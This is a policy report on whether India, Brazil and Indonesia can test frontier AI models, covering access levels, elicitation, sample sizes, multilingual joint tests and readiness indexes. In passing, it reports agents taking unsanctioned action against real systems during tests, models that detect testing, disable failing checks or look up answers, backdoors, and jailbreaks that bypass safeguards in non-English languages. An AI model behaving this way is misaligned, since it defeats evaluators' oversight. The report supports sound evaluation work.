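# Can India, Brazil and Indonesia evaluate frontier AI, and what does the answer mean for global coordination?

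## The countries, the technology and the question

India, Brazil and Indonesia are large democracies where a great many people use advanced artificial intelligence. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable models. The three countries therefore have to govern a technology that foreign firms design, train and mostly run, and they cannot govern it well without a way to find out what a particular model can do.

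### Frontier models and who builds them

General-purpose AI means AI models that can do many kinds of task and on which other companies build products. ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, runs on such models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than thirty countries and international bodies, describes how developers make them. A program called a neural network processes an enormous amount of text, images or other data, and each time it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between its units. These strengths are called the model's weights. Developers don't program the model's abilities directly, so even they have to test a finished model to learn what it can do. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

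A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Most people in the field roughly accept that definition but draw the line in different places. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes models that perform no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, includes models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) borrows the law's definition. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no numerical threshold because the boundary moves with the technology.

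A count of training operations is convenient for legislators, but it is becoming less informative. Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains have come increasingly from refinements after the initial training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers, which the count only partly captures. A model also keeps its abilities when it falls behind the frontier, including any that could help someone break into a bank.

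Frontier AI has few builders under any of these definitions. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. That year, 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier", so the development of frontier models is even more concentrated. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models, so companies make most decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

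### How the risks reach countries that build none

A person in one country can use a model trained in a second to attack a computer in a third. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they conclude that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. They leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is thinner. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon, though nobody knows how much the difficulty of getting materials still limits novices. An epidemic caused by such a weapon would spread beyond the country that trained the model.

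Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, judged that AI systems lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each disclosed that AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. An agent with an internet connection can reach servers in Brazil as easily as servers in the United States.

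The more ordinary danger is that models simply get things wrong, for example by inventing facts or writing faulty code. A hospital or power company that builds on a foreign model takes on its faults along with its abilities. Schwab and colleagues emphasize that training establishes a model's capabilities, that every product built on the model inherits them, and that nobody can see them all by looking at a single product. A regulator in Brasília could inspect the hospital's software carefully and still miss a fault in the underlying model.

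The United Nations panel found that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local habits. Its example is a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. India and Indonesia each have hundreds of languages. A laboratory in California is unlikely to test many of them, which seems to be one of the better arguments for local testing.

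### Testing, and why open weights change it

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model fail or cause harm, for instance by rewording a forbidden request until the model complies. Verification, by contrast, means checking that a state or company is doing what it said it would do.

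AI companies design most of the safety tests for their own models. According to the United Nations panel, government experts mainly receive whatever test data the developers choose to share, whereas medicines and aircraft go through rigorous independent assessment. The tests can also be unreliable, because a model may have memorised the answers during training or may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

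How much an outsider can test depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and decides who may examine the model. The weights of an open-weight model can be downloaded by anyone, and anyone with enough computing power can run and test it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that most of these releases, though often called "open source", leave out the training data and the training process. A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but cannot take them back once they are public.

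Open-weight models appeal to governments whose countries build no frontier models because sensitive data can stay in the country and no foreign firm can cut off the service. But the United Nations panel notes that users can remove the safeguards with further training and that the developer cannot monitor for misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats the risk as global because people can deploy these models anywhere, including in countries with no frontier developers. These are the models Indonesia could most easily test, but nobody could recall them if the test went badly.

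### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI and develops testing methods, whatever its official name. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) traces the idea to the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Until then, companies had typically briefed officials on the risks of their models. At the summit, the participating companies committed to independent testing, and Britain set up an institute to do some of it. The United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the European Union soon followed. By June 2024 the British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, had tested five models.

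In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to link their institutes in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. India, Brazil and Indonesia did not sign it. India had signed the Bletchley declaration and joined a broader ministerial statement at Seoul. Mohanty and Bharadwaj, who made the case for an Indian institute, were urging India's government to formally discuss whether the country needed one.

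The name "AI safety institute" covers different kinds of bodies. The American institute began inside a standards agency, and Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre. The European Union's AI Office has legal powers under the AI Act, while the British institute has no regulatory powers. A country can therefore announce an AI safety institute without gaining any power to compel developers.

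### Why these three countries

The first reason is population. India has more than 1.4 billion people, Indonesia more than 280 million and Brazil more than 210 million, together nearly a quarter of the world's population.

They are also among the biggest users of the technology. India had 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, second only to the United States, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (TechRepublic, *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market*, 2026). In August OpenAI (2026) named Brazil as one of ChatGPT's three largest markets, with about 215 million messages a day. Indonesia was in the top five by weekly users in September 2025, according to Carmona's *OpenAI launches low-cost ‘ChatGPT Go’ plan in Indonesia* (2025).

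These figures come from one company, cover one product, and count users rather than revenue. Most ChatGPT users don't pay, according to the foreword to OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026). The three markets do matter to OpenAI, which launched its cheaper subscription, ChatGPT Go, first in India and then in Indonesia. But a government that threatened to shut the company out might have less leverage than the number of users suggests.

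Foreign models can reach Indonesian customers through a local network. For example, the Indonesian mobile operator Telkomsel sells ChatGPT Go together with mobile data for the app, from 50,000 rupiah (about $3), according to Marketing-Interactive's *Telkomsel, OpenAI launch SEA's first ChatGPT Go bundled plan in Indonesia*. Indonesian authorities can regulate Telkomsel directly, but OpenAI, an American company, decides how the model behaves and when a new one replaces it.

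The three countries also have international influence. Schwab and colleagues describe a class of states whose rules their neighbours copy and whose diplomats help write international norms, and they single out Brazil for legislating on AI before several members of the G7, a group of rich democracies. India hosted the 2026 AI Impact Summit, a successor to the Bletchley summit. Indonesia is the largest member of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. All three countries nominated experts to advise Bengio and colleagues. The United Nations panel has an Indian member and a Brazilian member but no Indonesian member.

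Even so, frontier risk may not be the top priority for the three governments. Schwab and colleagues observe that much AI policy outside the two leading countries aims at a fair share of the benefits, through computing power, skills and support for local languages, and that many governments find this the more pressing concern. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, argued similarly in a foreword to the work of Bengio and colleagues. He tied safety closely to inclusion and institutional readiness, and called for fair access to computing power and data. A testing body in New Delhi has to compete with these other priorities for money.

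### Middle-income countries and AI middle powers

The World Bank groups countries by gross national income per person. India is a lower-middle-income country, and Brazil and Indonesia are upper-middle-income countries. In the 2026 fiscal year, the lower-middle band ran from $1,136 to $4,495 a year and the upper-middle band from $4,496 to $13,935. The Bank adjusts the thresholds every July. Its latest revision, which holds until the end of June 2027, moved six countries up and none down. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* lists the six, and none of these three countries is among them.

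Average income is only a rough guide to what a state can afford. India is the poorest of the three per person but has by far the largest economy, and the cost of a national testing body does not grow much with population.

Much of the literature concerns a different group, the AI middle powers. These are countries or blocs that host no frontier developer but influence how models are used and regulated, and many are rich. The twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues study include Britain, Germany, Japan and Singapore. Only six are middle-income countries by the World Bank's classification: Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa. Indonesia is not in the sample, although it seems to fit the definition. The policy analyst Anton Leicht uses the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China, which excludes Brazil.

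The mismatch also runs the other way, since China is an upper-middle-income country that builds frontier models. Another label, the "Global Majority", is based on history. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, apply it to countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation.

Britain, Germany and Indonesia must all govern models built by companies elsewhere, but they differ greatly in how much they can spend per person and how many specialists they can hire. A finding about "middle powers" may be based mostly on the rich ones, and Britain's working institute is weak evidence that Indonesia could run one.

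### What needs answering

To evaluate frontier AI, India, Brazil and Indonesia each need skilled staff, computing power, sound test methods, access to the models, legal authority and a way to act on the results. The United Nations panel concluded that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models.

If a country cannot evaluate frontier AI well, other countries could be affected in two ways. Companies might engage in regulatory arbitrage, which means placing an activity in one jurisdiction to avoid stricter rules or enforcement in another. International agreements on AI safety could also be harder to verify, because a state that cannot examine a model will struggle to tell whether other parties are keeping their promises, or to prove that it is keeping its own. Neither consequence is certain. A company choosing where to operate, for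 example, may care much more about electricity, chips and customers than about how well the local government can test a model.

Governments and donors could pay for national institutes, shared regional testing, or better access to results that other countries already have. They cannot pay for everything, so it matters which option would do the most per dollar to help a government find out what a model does and act on what it learns.

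## What a government needs in order to test a frontier model

Following one evaluation from start to finish shows why a government must meet all six requirements, from access to the model to a way to act on the results. Suppose Brazil's government wants to know whether a new model would help criminals defraud bank customers in Portuguese.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Officials first have to decide why they are running the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers, starts with this question because the purpose shapes every later choice. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) includes advice from France's institute that testers should know which decision the test will inform and which results would change it.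 For example, if Brazil's central bank would issue the same warning whatever the score, it has no reason to pay for the test.

Officials also have to define exactly what to measure. "Fraud" covers writing a convincing message, impersonating a bank employee through a long chat, and moving the stolen money, and a model may be good at one but useless at another. A definition is bad if a model scores well on multiple-choice questions about fraud but can't keep up a false identity for ten minutes.

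A government also needs access to the model. Officials can sign up for the public version, but it may refuse most of their requests. Those refusals are evidence about the safeguards, but they reveal little about what the model could do without them. Officials also have to check which version they are using, because companies that host the same model sometimes run it at lower numerical precision or let it read less text at once, which can make it perform worse. A quick comparison with the developer's published scores will usually reveal this.

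A government also needs tasks to test the model on. Two free software packages, Inspect from Britain and Moonshot from Singapore, include many public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. But public benchmarks become less useful over time. Once every leading model gets nearly full marks, a benchmark is "saturated" and no longer distinguishes between them. Models may also have memorised the answers, which testers can detect when a model does much worse on similar unpublished questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian ministry that houses the country's AI safety institute, argues that testers can reduce this risk substantially only by keeping a large proportion of their questions private. A private set of fraud tasks in Portuguese would therefore be useful to other governments too.

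A model that fails with one prompt may succeed with a better one. Testers therefore try different wordings and give the model more time to reason, which is called capability elicitation. Too little elicitation makes a dangerous model look harmless. But testers can also fit their prompts too closely to a particular set of tasks, which makes the model look more capable than it is. The International Network recommends splitting the tasks into three separate groups, with two to five tasks for exploration, roughly 70–80% for tuning the prompts, and 20–30% for the final score. Tuning on the final group is part of what it calls "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". If the score drops sharply between the tuning group and the final group, the testers have probably fitted their prompts to the tuning tasks.

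Running the test takes computing power, or money to rent it. Another AI model often grades the answers, since people can't read all of them, and human graders check a sample. Many problems at this stage don't show in the average score. A model may look up the answers online, disable a check that it is failing, or behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Testers find these problems by reading the transcripts. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced four failures in ten attempts at one cybersecurity task to an error in the instructions, which named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py".

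If the model completes 30% of the fraud tasks, that score means little without a baseline. An earlier model's score would show whether the danger is growing. To learn whether the model makes criminals more effective, officials would need a human uplift study, which compares people who use the model with people who have only an internet search. The comparison group also needs enough people, because with five volunteers the margin of error would be so wide that the results would be consistent with almost any effect.

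The report should then give the purpose, the method, the exact version and settings, the uncertainty and any conflict of interest. A reader in another ministry needs these details to judge how far to trust the result. ISED also advises testers to withhold some details from the public. The most effective prompts, for example, would help fraudsters, but the developer needs them to fix the problem.

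Finally, a government needs someone who can act on the results. It could press the developer for stronger safeguards, warn the banks, keep the model out of public services or, where the law allows, restrict its sale. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacked the power to act on its findings, and that only the European Union legally requires developers to evaluate their models. A body without such powers can still be useful, but only if a regulator is ready to act on its results.

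The six requirements follow from these steps. Testers need access to the model. Skilled staff choose the risk, write the tasks and notice when a score looks wrong, and sound methods help them avoid false conclusions. Computing power matters most for open-weight models, which testers may run on their own machines. A government can use legal power to make a developer open a model for testing and to restrict the model afterwards. A way to act is a separate requirement because a regulator can have every power it needs and still have no procedure for receiving a technical finding and deciding what to do about it.

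A government can copy testing methods from outside, rent computing power and obtain access to models through a voluntary agreement. Other needs are harder to meet this way. Brazil, for example, will have more trouble finding people abroad who understand Brazilian bank fraud, and no foreign institute can exercise Brazil's legal powers.

### Levels of access

The public interface is the weakest form of access. A tester can use it to prove that a released model does something harmful for an ordinary user. Finding no harm proves much less, because safeguards may hide an ability and request limits may keep the sample small. Still, *IndicSafe* (2026) tested the safety of ten models through their programming interfaces, using 6,000 prompts for each model across 12 Indic languages.

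A developer can also give testers an interface without safeguards, either by switching off the filters or by supplying a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers can then estimate what a criminal could do after getting past the safeguards, and compare the results with the public version to see how much protection the safeguards add. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, still class this as "black-box" access because testers see only the model's inputs and outputs. They point out that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and that black-box tests have been unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour.

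A developer can give any depth of access before release, when the results can still affect whether and how it releases the model. But time is usually short. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers have rarely given early access more than a few weeks before launch. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, whereas Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, testers usually have no time to design new tests, so a Brazilian team would need its Portuguese tasks ready before the developer offered access. The model may also change between the test and the launch. A developer can also limit who uses a model at all, as Anthropic has done with Claude Mythos.

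Access to a model's weights provides the strongest evidence, because testers can examine its internal activity and train it further to bring out abilities that prompting misses. If the model still fails a task after determined retraining, that is far better evidence that it lacks the ability than a refusal on a website, though it is not proof. Anyone with the skills and hardware can do this testing on an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model can let testers do much of the same work on its premises or through a controlled interface, without handing over a copy. Under intermediate, "grey-box" arrangements, testers see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, or retrain it on their own data.

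Developers reasonably object that deeper access makes leaks more likely. A tester who sees those probabilities can work out parts of a model's design. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage the risk with tools that are common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and records of who opened which file. But a new institute in Jakarta would still have to show that it could keep secrets before a developer gave it much access.

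### How many tasks are enough

Suppose that a model passes about half the tasks in a Hindi test. If the tasks are a random sample of the ones that matter, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. With p = 0.5 and n = 100, the margin is 9.8 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 60%. With 400 tasks it is 4.9 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

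Comparisons are harder, because both scores are uncertain. If a model passes 58 of 100 English tasks and 50 of 100 Hindi tasks, the margin on the eight-point gap is about 14 points, so the gap may be chance. With 400 tasks in each language, the margin falls to about 7 points, and the same gap is probably real. Seah and colleagues gave each model 156 tasks per language, and one model passed 57% in English and 48% in Hindi. If those results are treated as two independent samples, the margin on the nine-point gap is about 11 points, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gap is real. Matching each Hindi task with its English original could narrow the margin.

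Elicitation makes a small test even smaller. If a ministry has 100 Portuguese tasks and uses 70 to 80 of them for tuning, only 20 to 30 remain for the final score, which then has a margin of error of 18 to 22 points. Repeating the same tasks helps only a little, because it averages out the model's randomness but doesn't show whether the tasks are typical. In the cybersecurity tests by Seah and colleagues, the uncertainty stopped falling after about five attempts.

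Small tests can miss rare failures. A model that gives no dangerous answers to 100 prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, which would mean many dangerous answers in a country with millions of users.

### What the International Network has agreed

The International Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only middle-income country among them. The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published eight points of agreement the following February. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets them out. Most are standard scientific practice. Testers should state their purpose, make their work repeatable, check its quality even when money is short, report each evaluation separately, state the uncertainty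 and write headline findings that a non-specialist can understand. They should also decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its typical performance, and choose the settings accordingly. The last point is that testers should consider different languages and cultures.

The members did not settle whether every evaluation should start from a theory of how the measured ability leads to harm, what testers with little money should do first, how much to publish, how rigid report templates should be, or how to test whole products.

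The more detailed *Best Practice* followed in July 2026, but its scope is narrow. It covers how to run automated tests, in which software grades the answers, once someone else has built them. It leaves out red-teaming, agents, human uplift studies, how likely a model is to misbehave, how to build new tests and how to interpret results, although it refers readers elsewhere for some of these. A government that followed the guide perfectly could run a borrowed test well, but Brazil's fraud question would also need several of the missing parts.

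NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), an announcement from the American standards agency, states that the United States takes part in the network to advance practices that "reflect American values", so its aims are not purely technical. India, Brazil and Indonesia can use the network's methods, but as non-members they have no vote on them.

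### What the joint tests found

The International Network has also run three joint tests, mainly to improve its methods. The United States, Britain, Singapore and Japan led the first, in November 2024. They tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. According to a summary by Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, multilingual testing looked feasible, but the institutes needed to align their methods.

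The second test, which the UK AI Security Institute dates to February 2025, was about safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered crime, privacy and intellectual property, and included attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. Human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Acceptance rates were slightly lower in most languages than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15% of the English rate.

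The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) announced the third test in July 2025, which moved on to agents. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages: English, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The agents used simulated tools, so no real money or data moved. The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%, far below the scores for conversation. These figures understate how safe the agents were, because an agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by being unable to use the tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed during execution. France's institute concluded that a single pass rate across such different tasks is extremely hard to interpret.

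Britain, Australia and the European Union ran the other part, on cybersecurity, with two open-weight models and two sets of hacking puzzles. The choice of puzzle set affected the success rate more than anything else they varied. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), made almost no difference. Between 13% and 40% of failed attempts, depending on the model, showed signs of a fault in the test environment, so the models may have looked weaker than they were.

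All these models are now old, so their scores are poor evidence about current models. The practical lessons are more relevant today, especially the one about faulty test environments, since a new institute would presumably make the same mistakes.

### Why English tests miss failures in other languages

Safeguards can be weaker outside English. Vij and colleagues found that models were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around their safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaks. In Malay and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. In a small, older experiment in *All Languages Matter* (2023), an early Claude model gave unsafe answers 18.5% of the time in Hindi and 6.2% in English. For an early Gemini model, the rates were 13.5%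 and 8.6%.

Models are not always safest in English, though. Both models in the second joint test handled privacy worse in English than in some other languages, and the smaller agent in the third passed more tasks in French than in English. A government therefore has to test a model in its own languages, because it can't reliably estimate those results by subtracting a few points from the English score.

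AI graders can also make mistakes. In the third joint test, the better of the two AI graders disagreed with human graders on 10% of fraud tasks in French and 27% in Hindi. The other disagreed on 44% in Hindi. AI graders were usually too lenient, so an institute that relied on them could miss a model's failures in Hindi and report that it was safe.

Translating a test is also difficult because services, speech and laws differ between countries. For the Hindi tasks, Singapore's institute replaced references to M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile-money service, with Airtel Money, and some bank account codes with UPI, India's instant payment system. Hindi speakers also mix in English words, which a literal translation would remove. A prompt about copying a T. S. Eliot poem did not test copyright violation for the Canadian graders, because his copyright had expired in Canada.

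A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. Canada's institute found that agents were harder to hijack in Farsi than in English when the user's request was innocent. The institute suspected that the agents couldn't follow the malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A reassuring result in Indonesian could have the same explanation, and might no longer hold for the next model.

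Neither the second nor the third joint test included Portuguese or Indonesian, and Hindi appeared only in the third. Malay is closely related to Indonesian, but in the second test a model confused Malay with similar languages, so the Malay results are a doubtful substitute for Indonesian ones. Models may well do better in Portuguese than in Telugu or Kiswahili because there is much more Portuguese text to train on, but that is an untested guess.

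### Testing a model and testing a product

Most people use AI models only through products, such as a bank's chatbot, in which a company has connected a model to its own data, filters and tools. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives examples of fabrication: a model might make up a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot might make up a refund policy, and an agent might pay the wrong refund. A high benchmark score for the model doesn't rule out any of these errors.

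Product testers therefore work differently. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot, described in *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) reports that participants rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks and mostly relied on test data made for the particular use. There is no universal pass mark. The Singapore institute suggests listing the failures nobody would accept, and otherwise comparing the product with its previous version or with a person doing the same job.

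Both kinds of testing need all six requirements, but in different forms.

| Requirement | Testing a model | Testing a product |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | The model itself, ideally before release and without safeguards | The finished product, with its usual data, tools and filters |
| Skilled staff | AI engineers and specialists in the danger, such as cybersecurity | Engineers and people who know the sector, its customers and their language |
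| Computing power | Considerable for large open-weight models and long agent tests | Usually modest |
| Sound test methods | Thorough elicitation, private tasks and a baseline | Realistic tasks and a pass mark suited to the use |
| Legal power | Authority over a developer that is usually foreign | Authority over the local company that sells or uses the product |
| A way to act | Changes by the developer, or limits on the model | Repair or withdrawal of the product |

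Product testing is the more realistic starting point for Brazil, India or Indonesia, because a bank regulator already has authority over banks and can demand to see their chatbots. But testing a chatbot won't reveal whether the underlying model could help somebody attack the bank's computers. The bank also has to test its chatbot again whenever the developer replaces the model with a new version.

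## What comparisons between countries show

Two studies from 2026 compare countries on some of these requirements. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* uses public evidence to assess how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of frontier AI. Schwab and colleagues read the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions to find out who has to do what. Neither study measured how many testers a government employs or how much computing power those testers have, so the results can't show whether a country could run the Portuguese fraud test described above.

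### Readiness in 24 countries

The World Internet Conference assessed thirteen high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries, including Brazil and Indonesia, and a small group of poorer countries that includes India, Egypt and Ethiopia. The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, using laws, official websites, technical papers and other public sources up to 31 August 2026. One question, for example, was whether the country has a national AI safety institute, and another was whether a domestic institution has published red-teaming results for a particular model.

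The answers place each country in a tier, from S (highest) to D (lowest), on each of 22 indicators. The indicators cover six dimensions: institutions, technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, monitoring and response, accountability, and international cooperation. Each tier has fixed conditions. For an S on red-teaming, a country needs published red-teaming results, published evaluations of whole systems or agents, and arrangements for assessing safety before deployment. A country with only the published red-teaming results gets an A. The researchers treat S and A as "relatively stable arrangements" and don't combine the tiers into a score or a ranking.

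| Indicator | Share of the 24 countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Red-teaming, system evaluation and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Controlling how AI systems are deployed | About a fifth |

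Countries did better at writing standards than at testing compliance with them. The "fewer than 40%" figure amounts to at most nine of the 24 countries sampled, and more than half of the 24 are rich.

High-income countries were better prepared overall, including in safety research and evaluation. The upper-middle-income and poorer groups were well behind and about level with each other, though the poorer group was weaker in technical safety and evaluation.

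That last result is weak evidence about India. The dimension has four indicators, so three countries produce only twelve ratings, and changing one rating moves the group's result by eight percentage points. The result also combines India with Ethiopia, which has a far smaller economy. The upper-middle-income group includes China, which builds frontier models and so presumably raises the group's average for testing. Brazil and Indonesia may therefore be further behind than the average suggests.

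The publisher is an international organisation headquartered in Beijing, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). Two of the three people who led the work are at Beijing institutions and the third is at the University of Cambridge. Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and other Chinese companies, and China is one of the countries they helped to assess. These ties could bias the ratings, but the conditions for each tier are public, so anyone can check a rating against them. The report also doesn't rank countries, which removes an obvious temptation to place China near the top. In July another Chinese body, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, did publish a ranking. Its *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) announced an index of AI governance with China in second place.

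### How a country can score well without being able to test

Some tiers in the World Internet Conference's rules are easy to reach. On laws and policies, a national strategy and a set of ethical principles are enough for tier C. A country reaches tier B once someone has submitted an AI bill to its legislature, and tier A if a regulator has also held a meeting about a specific AI product. At tier A, the country's arrangements count as relatively stable, even though the bill isn't law.

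A country can earn marks for its offices in much the same way. It gets a C for organisation and resources if it has one permanent post responsible for AI governance, and a B if it also has a training programme for civil servants. The test is whether the post exists, so a vacant one might count.

The testing indicators have a different weakness. They cover "domestic institutions", not just the government. A single safety paper from a university earns a C for safety research, and published results from companies or universities can earn an A for red-teaming. A country with a few good university laboratories could therefore score well even if nobody in its government could test a model.

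By contrast, a country gets no credit for secret work, such as an intelligence agency's unpublished tests of models' hacking ability. Schwab and colleagues left out defence and national security because they couldn't tell an unpublished rule from one that didn't exist. Governments also differ in how much civilian work they put online. The World Internet Conference's researchers acknowledge this and warn that failing to find evidence of an arrangement doesn't prove it is missing.

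Some of their conditions are much stricter. A country can reach tier A for controlling deployment only if a regulator has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since the start of 2024, which may be why so few countries reach it. Such action is a much better sign of governance capacity than a strategy is, although a country could miss out because no case had come up.

Cybersecurity assessments can give a country credit for what it has done without showing whether it worked. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) examines the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model, which assessors have used more than 120 times in over 85 countries. Officials, companies and civil society groups meet in workshops, and assessors use the discussions to place the country on a five-stage scale from "start-up" to "dynamic". A country can do well on public awareness because it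 has run a national campaign, even if few people saw or understood it.

Albayaydh and Flechais draw on their experience of these assessments, earlier fieldwork in Jordanian homes and fifteen published country reports. Jordan has a data protection law and a national cybersecurity strategy, but a domestic worker there may not know that her employer's smart camera is filming her or where to complain. This evidence is about households, not AI laboratories, so it is only a parallel. But a donor who concludes that a country's AI institute can test models just because it exists makes the same mistake as someone who assumes that Jordan's law and strategy protect domestic workers.

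Albayaydh and Flechais report that maturity scores influence hundreds of millions of dollars of donor spending, which gives governments a reason to create whatever the assessors count. They also cite a comparison of seven leading AI-readiness indexes that found an average correlation of only 33–47%. If these are ordinary correlation coefficients, one index accounts for about 11–22% of the variation in another (0.33² to 0.47²). A country's position may therefore depend as much on the choice of index as on what its government has done. A funder deciding whether to support a testing body in Jakarta would do better to ignore the overall score and look at the evidence behind the one or two indicators that concern testing.

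### Many provisions, few binding duties

Schwab and colleagues avoided some of these problems by recording what each document requires, though their sample leaves out Indonesia. Five researchers looked for provisions, each normally one section of a document, in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models and verifying claims about them, prohibiting particular uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. When they searched a jurisdiction fully and found nothing in an area, they recorded the absence. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

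Of the 382 provisions found in 101 documents, only 85 (22%) are in binding law. The other 297 are in guidance, strategies and bills. The European Union and Brazil account for more than half of the 85 binding provisions.

Evaluation has even less legal backing. Sixteen jurisdictions have a total of 136 provisions on evaluation or verification, but only six are binding. Two of the six set up institutions without requiring anyone to evaluate anything. A third has the European Commission assess certain systems before they reach the market, and a fourth requires audits of AI in Brazil's courts. Only the other two, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 framework act, impose an evaluation duty on the company that built the model. The paper's abstract mentions only the EU as having such a duty, but the paper's detailed count includes South Korea.

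Even the EU and Korea disagree about which models matter most. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Korea sets its threshold at 10^26 and adds conditions about how advanced the model is and how severe its effects could be. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the EU's strictest rules but outside Korea's class of high-performance models.

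Most of the 136 provisions also require little of the tester. Ninety allow or require self-assessment, and thirty allow testing by an independent third party, with some overlap. The great majority name a kind of test without defining a failing result. Human uplift testing appears only twice, in the EU's code of practice and in a British document. A ministry that copied a typical provision would still have to work out what to test and what score would be a concern.

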